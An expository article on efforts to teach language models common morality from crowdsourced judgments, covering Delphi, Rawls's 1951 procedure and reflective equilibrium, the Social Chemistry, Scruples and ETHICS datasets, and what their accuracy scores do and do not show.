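# Learning common morality from crowdsourced judgments: Delphi and its successors

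## What it means to learn common morality from many people's judgments

Common morality is the body of moral norms that ordinary thoughtful people supposedly share and use in everyday judgment, such as keeping promises and not stealing. Since 2020 several groups of computer scientists have tried to teach it to language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text. They gathered many ordinary people's verdicts on particular acts and trained a model to predict them, rather than writing the norms into the program. The best-known result is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers, people whom researchers pay per task to write or label examples online. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a verdict, such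 as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

Both answers look right, but there are two quite different things they could be right about.

### What "it's bad" states

Someone who says "it's bad" in conversation usually means that one should not do it. Philosophers call a claim about what one ought to do normative, or prescriptive. Descriptive ethics studies what people in fact judge right or wrong and takes no position on whether they are correct. In Jiang and colleagues' example, "people think abandoning babies is bad" is descriptive, and "abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. They classify Delphi as descriptive. On that reading, the output "it's bad" is a prediction that people like those who supplied the training data would call the action bad. In the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi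 experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues specify that these people are US participants and say that releasing the judgments does not mean endorsing them as correct.

A model's output can be read as a prediction of people's judgments or as moral advice, and it can be true on one reading and false on the other. If nearly everyone in a town approves of beating children, a model that returns "it's okay" has predicted their judgment correctly, but most readers will think the output false as moral advice. Collecting more verdicts in the town would make the prediction more reliable but would not improve the advice.

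It is easy to confuse what is actually good or bad with what people consider good or bad, because the same words can refer to both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* notes that "morality" has both uses. "Normative" is even more confusing, because in philosophy it means prescriptive, while social scientists also use it for whatever most members of a population do or think. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world but still harmed people. They add that the two senses influence each other, since people are more likely to say that one should avoid an act if they believe that most others avoid it.

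Delphi's developers prefer to compare it to an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country, and nobody takes its staff to be recommending those answers. The comparison fits what the developers intend, but it fits what a user sees less well, because a survey table names a country and gives a percentage, while a Delphi answer such as "it's bad" includes neither.

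### Rawls's procedure of 1951

Delphi's developers trace their approach of working from many particular judgments towards a general morality to the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding whose interest should prevail when interests conflict. He took as his model inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports a conclusion. Logicians look for the rules behind the inferences that careful people already accept, and Rawls proposed to do the same with moral judgments.

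Rawls began by defining a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average person knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, by which Rawls meant following evidence, looking for reasons on each side, being open to changing position, and allowing for one's own prejudices. The judge must also be able to imagine every interest in the dispute as if it were their own. Rawls did not define competence by a person's opinions. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable because competent judges apply it, which would be circular if accepting the principle were what made them competent. He also refused to define competence by race, class or group, a practice he regarded as the mark of an ideology.

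Only some of what these people say counts. Rawls set seven conditions for a considered judgment:

- the judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other;
- the judge stands to gain nothing personally;
- the case involves a real conflict of interests, so hypothetical cases are out, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially hard;
- a careful inquiry into the facts came first, and everyone concerned had a chance to speak;
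- the judge feels certain;
- competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way;
- the judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

The last condition again guards against circularity, since a principle cannot be tested fairly on verdicts that it produced. The sixth condition bears most on crowdsourcing. In Rawls's example, a third of the judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way, and a third cannot say. None of those verdicts is a considered judgment, so his procedure drops them all.

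The next step is what Rawls called an explication: a set of principles such that any competent person who deliberately applied them to the same cases would reach the verdicts the judges had reached without them. An explication does not explain what caused the judgments or what moral words mean. It must be expressible in ordinary language and should use as few principles as possible. One of Rawls's candidates was that nobody may deny a claim for the sake of another unless there is good evidence that satisfying the first would directly and substantially interfere with the second. He tried it on the Inquisition, which defended its persecution of heretics by arguing that their teaching increased the number of the damned. No acceptable evidence supported that belief, so the principle implies that the persecution was unjust, which is the verdict people have settled on.

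Rawls would call a principle justified only if it passed four tests. It had to match the judgments of competent judges, be able to gain their acceptance after open discussion, and settle cases that had perplexed them. Fourth, when the principle conflicted with their judgments, the judges should sometimes keep the principle and give up the judgments. For example, people often blame others for traits those people could not have chosen to change. When shown the rule that no one should be condemned for such traits, many decide that the blame was a mistake and keep the rule.

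### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls named this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium in his 1971 book on justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a process of revising principles and judgments to fit each other, while also taking arguments and background theories into account. A person starts from considered judgments and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may amend the principle or decide that the judgment was wrong, and continues until principles and judgments agree. Even the firmest convictions, such as the rejection of racial discrimination, are only provisional fixed points. In the narrow version of the method, the principles merely tidy up the judgments the person already had. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person considers rival principles and the arguments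 for them, and may end up with a very different moral outlook.

According to Jiang and colleagues, Rawls began with a purely bottom-up method, which moved from particular judgments to general patterns, and added top-down principles in 1971 because a crowd's judgments can carry prejudices that the whole crowd shares. This is roughly right about the emphasis but oversimplifies the history, since the fourth test in Rawls's 1951 paper already allowed a principle to overrule a judgment. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, finds significant differences between the 1951 and 1971 accounts of how describing morality relates to justifying it, and warns that Rawls's writings contain no single notion of reflective equilibrium. One difference matters for automating the method. In 1951, Rawls was concerned with what is constant across the verdicts of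 a group of judges. In reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a deliberator works on his or her own convictions, and a principle has no force until that person is persuaded of it. A table of other people's verdicts can therefore inform the process but cannot carry it out. Delphi's developers accept that their system supplies only the bottom-up half.

### How a model learns verdicts

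The training data are pairs. Each pair consists of a situation in words, *x*, and a verdict that somebody recorded for it, *y*. The model is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ (Delphi has about 11 billion). Earlier training on ordinary text has already set these so that the model handles English sentences. Given a situation, it computes a probability for each possible verdict. A training program then takes a few pairs at a time, checks how much probability the model gave to the recorded verdict, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given it more. Over *N* pairs, the quantity it tries to make small is

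L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The penalty for a single pair is zero if the model assigns the recorded verdict a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose ten annotators judge the same act, and seven call it wrong and three call it acceptable. Under this formula, the penalty over those ten pairs is smallest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of exactly 0.7. If the system then prints only its most probable verdict, it prints "it's wrong" and leaves out the three annotators' disagreement. The system thus gives the majority verdict, even though nobody took a vote when assembling the data. Rawls wanted rules that an average competent person could grasp and apply, but training produces only parameters that reproduce verdicts.

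Researchers hold back some pairs to test whether a model has learned something more general than its training examples. Delphi's data contain about 1.39 million pairs for training and roughly 140,000 each for tuning and for the final test. Held-out accuracy is the share of held-back pairs on which the model's verdict matches the recorded human one. Delphi's headline figure is 92.8%. In the earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" that often, but the accurate description is the one in their 2025 version, that its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels.

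Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. When the task is to separate bad acts from all others, a program that always gave the most common answer would be right on 66.1% of Delphi's examples. The held-out pairs come from the same datasets as the training pairs, so they record the verdicts of similar people about similar situations. High accuracy on them is good evidence that the model can predict more verdicts of that kind, but little evidence that it can predict other people's.

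How far the annotators agree among themselves is a separate quantity, inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is the share of examples on which two annotators give the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators each call 70% of acts acceptable and 30% bad, and agree on 85 acts out of 100. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is 0.27 / 0.42, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

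A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with one another. If a dataset keeps only the majority label for each act, a two-to-one vote looks the same as a three-to-zero vote, and a model can match every label while contradicting a third of the people on many of them. Agreement also depends on which questions are asked. Divisive matters such as mercy killing and capital punishment were deliberately left out of ETHICS, one of Delphi's source datasets, so high agreement on the remaining questions partly reflects that choice.

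### Convergence, transfer and authority

The hope behind much of this work is that morality has a universal core and that a machine can learn it. That hope contains three claims, which need different evidence.

Convergence is the claim that people everywhere give the same verdicts on some class of acts. It concerns only people, so interviewers could test it without a computer. The significance of any agreement depends heavily on how the acts are described. Agreement about which killings are wrong would be a more substantial finding than agreement that murder is wrong, because "murder" already means a killing that the speaker condemns. Rawls thought that the variety of moral codes did not refute the existence of a constant element, since he was looking for it in the considered judgments of competent judges and not in customs. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim harder to test, because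 one can always set aside a dissenting society's verdicts as not properly considered. Data from a single country cannot establish convergence, whether the claim covers all verdicts or only considered ones. Jiang and colleagues expect that drawing judgments from particular countries or languages, rather than the entire globe, would produce different pictures of what people share.

Transfer is the claim that a model trained on some people's verdicts predicts the verdicts of others. The test is to train on one population and measure accuracy on another. Transfer and convergence can each occur without the other, so successful transfer does not prove convergence. A model can fail on a point where people hardly differ. For example, Delphi returns "cruel" for torturing a cat "in secret" but "okay" for doing it "if others don't see it", which reflects a fault in the model rather than moral disagreement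 among humans. A model can also succeed where people do differ, if its training text contained information about the difference. Delphi returns "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam, and its developers count both as correct. Accurate prediction across populations is therefore evidence of a shared core only where the model could not have made those predictions from knowledge of local customs.

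Authority is the claim that the shared verdicts ought to guide what people or machines do. Because this claim is normative, neither a survey nor an accuracy score can establish it alone. Jiang and colleagues say it requires further arguments, which they do not provide, but they sketch how a believer in objective moral truth might begin. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often closer to the truth than a typical guess, and moral judgments might average out in the same way. But averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions. If most of the guessers share a bias, a larger crowd gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The same researchers see this danger in crowdsourced verdicts, which can reflect shared prejudice.

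Even universal agreement on a moral code would not make it morality in the normative sense. *The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines morality in that sense as the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. What everyone accepts now could differ from what everyone would accept under those conditions, which is why Rawls specified his judges and their circumstances so carefully. Jiang and colleagues also argue for starting from the crowd on the grounds that society has reached no consensus on general moral principles, and scientists who picked some would be imposing their own. This is a reason to distrust the scientists' choice of principles, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should follow the crowd's verdict on a given act.

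## Three datasets of everyday moral judgments: Social Chemistry, Scruples and ETHICS

Researchers had published several large collections of everyday moral judgments before Delphi appeared, and Delphi's developers merged much of that material into their training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank. Three of those collections date from 2020: Social Chemistry 101, Scruples, and the commonsense morality part of ETHICS. All three take situations from the same web forum, where users vote on who behaved badly. Social Chemistry leaves out the votes, Scruples includes them, and ETHICS includes only the posts on which nearly all voters agreed, so the datasets differ greatly in what they can show about how far people share a morality.

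### The forum and its votes

The forum is r/AmItheAsshole, on the discussion website Reddit. A user describes a conflict, often with a relative, partner or roommate, and asks who was in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five standard abbreviations, which mean that the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is wrong, nobody is wrong, or the story leaves out something the voter needs to know. In one post, the poster had shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and a friend called this rude. All seven recorded voters blamed the salesman.

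Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) chose the forum for *Scruples* because its stories come from people's own lives. They argue that published fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people usually meet, and that scenarios invented by crowdworkers often contain giveaway wording that a model can exploit. But people mostly post on the forum when they doubt their own conduct or when someone they know has objected to it, and they rarely ask about acts that are obviously acceptable. Disagreement is therefore probably more common on the forum than it is about everyday acts in general.

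### Rules of thumb and guesses about agreement

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) uses the titles of about 30,000 posts from this forum, but not the votes. The rest of its 104,000 situations come from r/confessions, another Reddit forum; ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about daily life; and Dear Abby, a US newspaper advice column. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations. Each rule of thumb is a one-sentence norm made of a judgment and an action, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am".

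One of the situations is punching a friend who stole from you. Its rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal from others, and that it is OK to want revenge. The first rule applies to the narrator's conduct, the second to the friend's, and the third to the narrator's wish for revenge, which it excuses without excusing the punch. A single verdict on the punch would omit most of these distinctions.

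Next, a worker splits one rule into a judgment and an action. For the first rule, the judgment is "it is unacceptable" and the action is injuring a person. The worker then answers multiple-choice questions about whether the rule belongs to morality, social norms, advice or plain description, and which broad moral concerns it touches, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Other questions cover how good or bad the action is on a five-point scale, whether it is legal, and how much social pressure there is for or against it. The dataset has 12 such dimensions and over 4.5 million annotations.

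One question bears directly on common morality because it asks workers what portion of people probably agree with a rule. They can answer under 1%, 5 to 25%, about half, 75 to 90%, or over 99%. Each answer is one worker's estimate of other people's opinions, so it measures agreement only indirectly. It can separate rules that the worker thinks are widely accepted from rules that the worker knows are contested. But someone whose friends all think alike will tend to guess high, and if the 137 workers are similar, they could all guess high. For most rules, only one worker answered the questions, but 50 workers judged each rule in one set of 400. That set is useful for studying disagreement because researchers can compare the workers' guesses with how much their judgments actually varied.

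Disagreement can also enter the dataset when workers write opposing rules for the same situation, though this happened less often than one might hope. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used the Reddit portion to explain why individual forum users voted as they did. It found that many situations had only a few rules, and that in most of these the rules supported just one side. To cover both sides, the paper made new rules by reversing the judgments in existing ones.

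In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers turn Social Chemistry norms into 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each story contains a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that breaks it, and the consequence of each action. The researchers avoided controversial norms when choosing prompts, and dropped about 2,000 of some 14,000 finished stories as inadequate.

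### Predicting the spread of votes

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi kept the material that Social Chemistry left out, collecting 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019 and 626,714 judgments from the comments. A program identified the judgments by their abbreviations and counted only direct replies to the post, so that arguments between commenters would not add votes. The median story has eight votes, and a few have thousands. In the development set, 54.4% of votes were for blaming the other person, 29.8% for blaming the post's author, 8.9% for blaming nobody, 4.8% for blaming everybody, and 2.1% for requesting more information.

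Lourie and colleagues ask a model to predict the share of votes for each judgment of a story, rather than just the majority label as was usual, because they regard disagreement as a real feature of the community. Earlier work on language data had often treated disagreement as noise from careless annotators. A model that has learned the forum's norms should predict that one story will get eight votes out of eight against its author and another five out of eight.

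Lourie and colleagues also wanted to separate two kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary model gives each verdict a single probability, and a probability of 0.5 is ambiguous. It could mean that the forum is likely to split evenly, or that the forum is likely to be nearly unanimous but the model can't predict which way. They therefore changed the model's last step to output five positive numbers, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a spread of likelihood over all the ways a community could divide among the five verdicts. With only two verdicts, the numbers (50, 50) would put most of the likelihood close to an even split, while (0.1, 0.1) would have the same average but put most of the likelihood close to the two unanimous outcomes.

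Training on all the votes improved predictions slightly. The researchers measured predictions by cross-entropy, the penalty described in the previous section, averaged with each verdict weighted by its share of a story's votes. Lower is better, and a model that gave every verdict the same probability would score 1.609. RoBERTa, a language model Facebook released in 2019, scored 1.043 when trained on majority labels and 1.027 when trained on the full votes.

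### The best score any model could reach

Even a model that perfectly predicted the majority view of a divided forum would get some verdicts wrong. Suppose 60% of all users would blame the person who wrote a post, 40% would not, and a random eight of them vote. The majority of the eight would match the majority of the forum about 59% of the time. The vote would be tied about 23% of the time. The minority view would win about 17% of the time, and in those cases the model's prediction would be wrong.

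A score of, say, 0.5 is therefore hard to judge without knowing the highest score that was possible. For tasks with clear answers, researchers usually take human performance as the target. That works badly here, since one person asked to guess a forum's verdict mostly has his or her own view to go on. Lourie and colleagues instead estimate the score of an imaginary forecaster who knows the exact shares in which the whole community would divide on each story but not which members voted. For story *i*, they write *p*ᵢ for those shares, *N*ᵢ for the number of votes and *Y*ᵢ for the observed counts, and assume

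pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α),  Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ)

Under the first part, the shares vary from story to story in a pattern that α describes. Under the second, the votes on each story are *N*ᵢ independent draws from the community. The researchers fit α to all the stories at once, then combine it with each story's own votes to get a distribution of plausible shares for that story, Dirichlet(α + Yᵢ). They draw one set of shares for every story from these distributions, score the draw against the recorded votes as if a model had predicted it, and repeat this thousands of times. The average score is the estimated ceiling. In simulations that resembled the real data, where they knew the right answer, the estimate was off by less than 1%.

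They applied the method to the anecdotes and to an easier companion set, Dilemmas, which has 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the posts' titles. For each pair, at least five crowdworkers chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each label, and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

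| Task | Best model in 2020 | Human | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Dilemmas | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

The best model came close to human performance on the short pairs, and was not far below the ceiling, but it did badly on the full stories. Lourie and colleagues infer that it struggled mainly to follow long, complicated narratives, since it had evidently learned many simple moral judgments. The comparison supports this inference, although the stories also had five possible answers and the pairs only two.

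The estimated ceiling assumes that voters judge independently, which is probably untrue on Reddit because users can read earlier comments before writing their own. The page shows the reply box above the comments, which may reduce their influence. If later voters still follow earlier ones, the recorded votes are more unanimous than people's private opinions, and the estimated ceiling is too high for those opinions.

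The disagreeing annotators also don't fall into a few clear groups. Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 additional annotators judge 20 of the pairs, to test whether a few underlying traits could explain who gave which answer. Their simple linear model left much of the variation unexplained.

### How ETHICS removed contested cases

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS for a different purpose, to test whether a language model knows widely shared moral judgments. In such a test, a disputed answer is a defect. ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four cover justice, virtues, duties and well-being. The fifth, commonsense morality, has about 21,800 first-person scenarios, and the model must decide whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they describe.

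About 10,000 of these scenarios are one or two sentences long. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote them in similarly worded pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in only one scenario of each pair. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four of them agreed. Readers are meant to assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

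The other 11,000 scenarios are one to six paragraphs long and come from r/AmItheAsshole. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them agreed. They removed highly political and sexual posts, then sampled from the rest to balance the two labels. In one post, labeled "clearly in the wrong", an unemployed engineer has told his wife and family that he found a job, but he spends his days in a public library.

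Unlike Scruples, ETHICS gave each comment's verdict as many votes as the comment had upvotes, which are clicks from readers who like it. A reader may upvote a comment because it is funny or well put, and early comments have more time to collect upvotes. So 95% of the votes for one verdict is weaker evidence of agreement than the same verdict from 95 out of 100 people answering separately.

The researchers set aside about 1,000 long posts on which voters split close to evenly, with between 40% and 60% on each side. One is by a man who, without asking his girlfriend, accepted a promotion that would tie him for 10 to 15 years to a town she wants to leave. The rest of the dataset's long posts are near-unanimous, because posts with 60% to 95% agreement were left out.

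The researchers also used these split posts to test whether models are less confident about posts that divide people. They measured how often a model ranked a random split post as more uncertain than a random clear one, where guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa-large scored 69%, and two other models scored 58% and 56%. Models that could usually predict the verdict on clear cases were thus poor at identifying unclear ones, even though the researchers had removed all the posts in between, which should have made the task easier.

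### Scores in 2020 and now

ETHICS has a normal test set and a hard one. To make the hard set, the researchers trained two small models on 80% of the examples and recorded their errors on the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits of the data. They put the examples with the largest errors in the hard set, to exclude scenarios that a model can solve from surface wording. This procedure probably also selects odd and mislabelled scenarios, because those produce large errors too, and the researchers describe a second round of agreement checks only for the normal set.

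The commonsense scores at the time were as follows, in per cent.

| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-3 was given at most 32 worked examples in its prompt, while the other models were trained on the dataset. GPT-3's score dropped the least on the hard set. This may be partly because the hard examples were selected using two small models, cut-down versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which put the larger versions at a particular disadvantage. Verdicts could be fragile even on easy cases. In one scenario, changing a woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered BERT-base's probability of "clearly wrong" from 55% to 46%, reversing the verdict.

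Models no longer need training on the dataset to do well on the short scenarios. For *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tried ten styles of prompt on four models from 2025. With the best prompt for each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched 96% of the labels, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 matched 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% and DeepSeek-V3.1 92%. GPT-4o reached a similar figure, 94.3%, on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart. Newer models may well do better, but they have little room to improve. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten annotators in India judge each short test scenario, and the majority view matched the dataset's labels 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. A model's remaining errors at this level could be moral mistakes, misread sentences or doubtful labels, and the score alone does not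 show which.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, got high scores without giving the models any human labels. They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. An algorithm assigned provisional labels to 1,024 commonsense scenarios and repeatedly revised them to find a set in which the model could predict each label well from the others. The resulting labels matched the human ones 86% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Mistral-7B, up from 65% and 67% when the researchers asked the models directly. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning, but the results may show only that ordinary text contains enough information to recover these particular verdicts. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models' training text may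 also have included some of its scenarios and their labels.

"Accuracy on ETHICS" can mean different things in different papers. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests only the short commonsense scenarios and counts only those on which the model gives a definite answer, so a model can decline difficult scenarios without lowering its score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) pairs an acceptable action with a wrong one and checks which the model prefers, which is easier than judging either alone. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) leaves commonsense morality out of its ETHICS sample.

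### Agreement after filtering

Thomas and colleagues also ran their four models on Scruples, asking for one of its five verdicts on each story. The best scores fell to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 59% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A program that always blamed the other person would match 54.4% of the individual votes in Scruples' development data. Scores were about 30 points lower than on ETHICS because the stories are longer, there are five possible answers, and many labels record a narrow majority among a handful of voters. The scores don't show how much each cause contributes, but even a model that understood every story perfectly would lose points where the vote was close.

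Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, which uses Social Chemistry's norms. GPT-5 picked the moral action in 98.8% of 400 Moral Stories. On Social Chemistry's five-point scale from very bad to very good, GPT-5 and two open models all scored between 50.2% and 56.8%. Here too the format accounts for part of the difference, because a model that answers "bad" where the worker chose "very bad" gets no credit. Moral Stories is also easier because its writers had to produce one action that follows an uncontroversial norm and one that breaks it, which largely settles the answer in advance, whereas Social Chemistry's workers rated real situations.

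ETHICS was filtered for agreement at three stages. Its makers kept divisive topics out, asked the writers for clear cases, and then dropped the cases on which annotators disagreed. The last step alone would make the finished dataset show high agreement even if the labels were random. If the five annotators had labelled every short scenario by tossing a coin, at least four would have matched on 37.5% of the scenarios (12 of the 32 possible outcomes), and those scenarios would have passed the filter. Average agreement on them would be 83%.

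Models predict the ETHICS labels very well, which they could not do if annotators had chosen the labels by tossing coins. High accuracy on ETHICS is therefore good evidence that English-speaking annotators agree about many acts and that a model can learn their verdicts. It doesn't show how large a part of everyday morality those acts make up. The share of scenarios that failed the filter would help to estimate this, because coin-tossing annotators would lose 62.5% of their scenarios and annotators who truly agreed would lose almost none. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report that share, and they state that they did not save the raw data. Even that share would have described only scenarios that somebody had written to be clear.

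Scruples includes the vote counts for each story, so readers can work out how divided the voters were. Lourie and colleagues do not say what share of the stories is divided, but their estimate of the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach on the anecdotes, 0.742, gives a good idea. A forecaster who knew the exact share of votes for each verdict would score 0 if the forum were always unanimous, and 0.693 if it always split evenly between two verdicts. Single votes on these stories are therefore, on average, slightly harder to predict than a coin toss, even for someone who knows those shares. The estimate applies to quarrels that people thought worth posting, and people probably disagree much less often about ordinary conduct.

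## Delphi: how it was trained and how well it predicted

Delphi's developers trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they built by converting existing datasets into one question-and-answer format, without collecting new moral judgments. Most of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items are rewordings of other items, and the crowdworkers who scored Delphi's answers were probably much like those who had supplied its training data. Both facts affect how to interpret Delphi's 92.8% accuracy.

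### How about 320,000 judgments became 1.7 million items

Jiang and colleagues built the Norm Bank from five sources: Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, the short commonsense scenarios of ETHICS, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (a 2020 collection of social media posts that crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness), and the pairs of short actions in Scruples. They left out the Scruples anecdotes and their vote counts, so each item in the Norm Bank has a single answer with no record of how many people disagreed.

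Every answer has two parts, a class and a short text such as "it's rude", except for the Scruples pairs, where the answer is the more acceptable action. The class is positive, negative, or discretionary (the choice is up to the individual). For a Social Chemistry rule of thumb, the question is the rule's action, the text is the rule's judgment, and the class comes from a worker's rating of how good or bad the action is.

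Templates then turned each judgment into several items. For example, one rule was that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The Norm Bank contains the action alone and the question "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" It also contains a longer version of each that adds the situation the worker wrote the rule for, in which a sudden change of plans has annoyed someone. The answer to all four is "It's okay". Actions from Moral Stories come in six forms, because the templates can also add the character's intention. A program also varied grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza"), punctuation and capital letters to make the model less sensitive to these differences.

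The developers used whole rules for the yes/no items. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "Yes, it's ok". A partly automatic procedure then reversed the judgment to produce "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", which has the answer "No, it's ok". Half of the yes/no statements therefore came from this procedure rather than from workers.

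| Source | Items | Forms of each judgment | Judgments behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, free-form | 971,620 | 4 | 243,000 |
| Social Chemistry, yes/no | 477,514 | 2 | mostly the same rules |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
| Scruples pairs | 28,296 | 1 | 28,000 at most |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | 2 | 14,000 |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | 20,948 | 2 | 10,000 |
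| Total | 1,670,620 | | about 320,000 |

The last column divides the number of items by the number of forms, assuming that each judgment appears in every form. The counts all divide evenly, which is consistent with this assumption. On this estimate, the original judgments make up less than a fifth of the advertised total.

Social Chemistry supplies 1,449,134 of the items, or 87%. Its rules came from 137 workers, and for most rules only one worker rated the action. Most of the training items therefore have one worker's judgment behind them, and any majority view in Delphi's verdicts comes from training on many such judgments.

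The conversion also produced approval where some annotators had merely found no fault. In ETHICS, annotators judged only whether the narrator had clearly done something wrong. They did not judge "I used the food with permission" to be clearly wrong, and its answer in the Norm Bank is "It's good", which the developers sampled from a list of phrases they had written. The developers treated the social media posts the same way, so posting something inoffensive counts as positive.

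### Three rounds of training

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. T5 takes in text and produces text for every task, so it can learn to answer questions without any change to its structure. Further training on six sets of questions about everyday physical and social knowledge turned T5-11B into UNICORN. The developers built Delphi on UNICORN because moral judgments often depend on such knowledge. For example, deciding whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that this could kill the child.

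In the last stage, the developers trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for 400,000 updates of 16 items each. This took roughly three days and covered the training data about four times. They mixed examples from the two main modes. In free-form mode, a user enters an act or a question, such as driving a friend to the airport without bringing one's license, and Delphi returns "it is irresponsible". In yes/no mode, a user enters a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi returns "no, women can".

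The UNICORN stage made little difference. Counting positive and discretionary judgments as one side, Delphi chose the recorded side on 93.5% of free-form items, compared with 93.3% for a version trained on the Norm Bank directly from T5-11B. Model size mattered somewhat more, since a version built on the much smaller T5-large scored 91.5%.

Delphi generates its class and its text one after the other, and nothing forces them to agree. In an example from the first version of the *Delphi* paper (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the text for wearing pajamas to a pajama party is "It's expected", but the class is negative.

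### What the 92.8% measures

For the headline score, Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 held-out items at random and showed Delphi's text answers to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers, which average to 92.8%. The items came from the validation set, which the developers also used to decide when to stop training. This reuse hardly affected the score, since the average on the separate test set was 93.0%.

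The other scores compare Delphi's answers with the recorded ones automatically. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, two classes | Free-form, raters | Yes/no, two classes | Yes/no, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 with no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | – | 68.1 | – |
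| Most common answer | 40.6 | 66.1 | – | 50.0 | – |

When Delphi had to choose among three classes, it got almost a fifth of the free-form items wrong. In about two thirds of those errors, it confused a good act with an optional one, so they disappear when positive and discretionary count as one class. Jiang and colleagues justify merging the two classes by saying that the border between them is vague. Eating apples, for example, is good for you but hardly a moral achievement. The merger is reasonable, but the higher accuracy that results shows only that Delphi can usually tell bad acts from all others.

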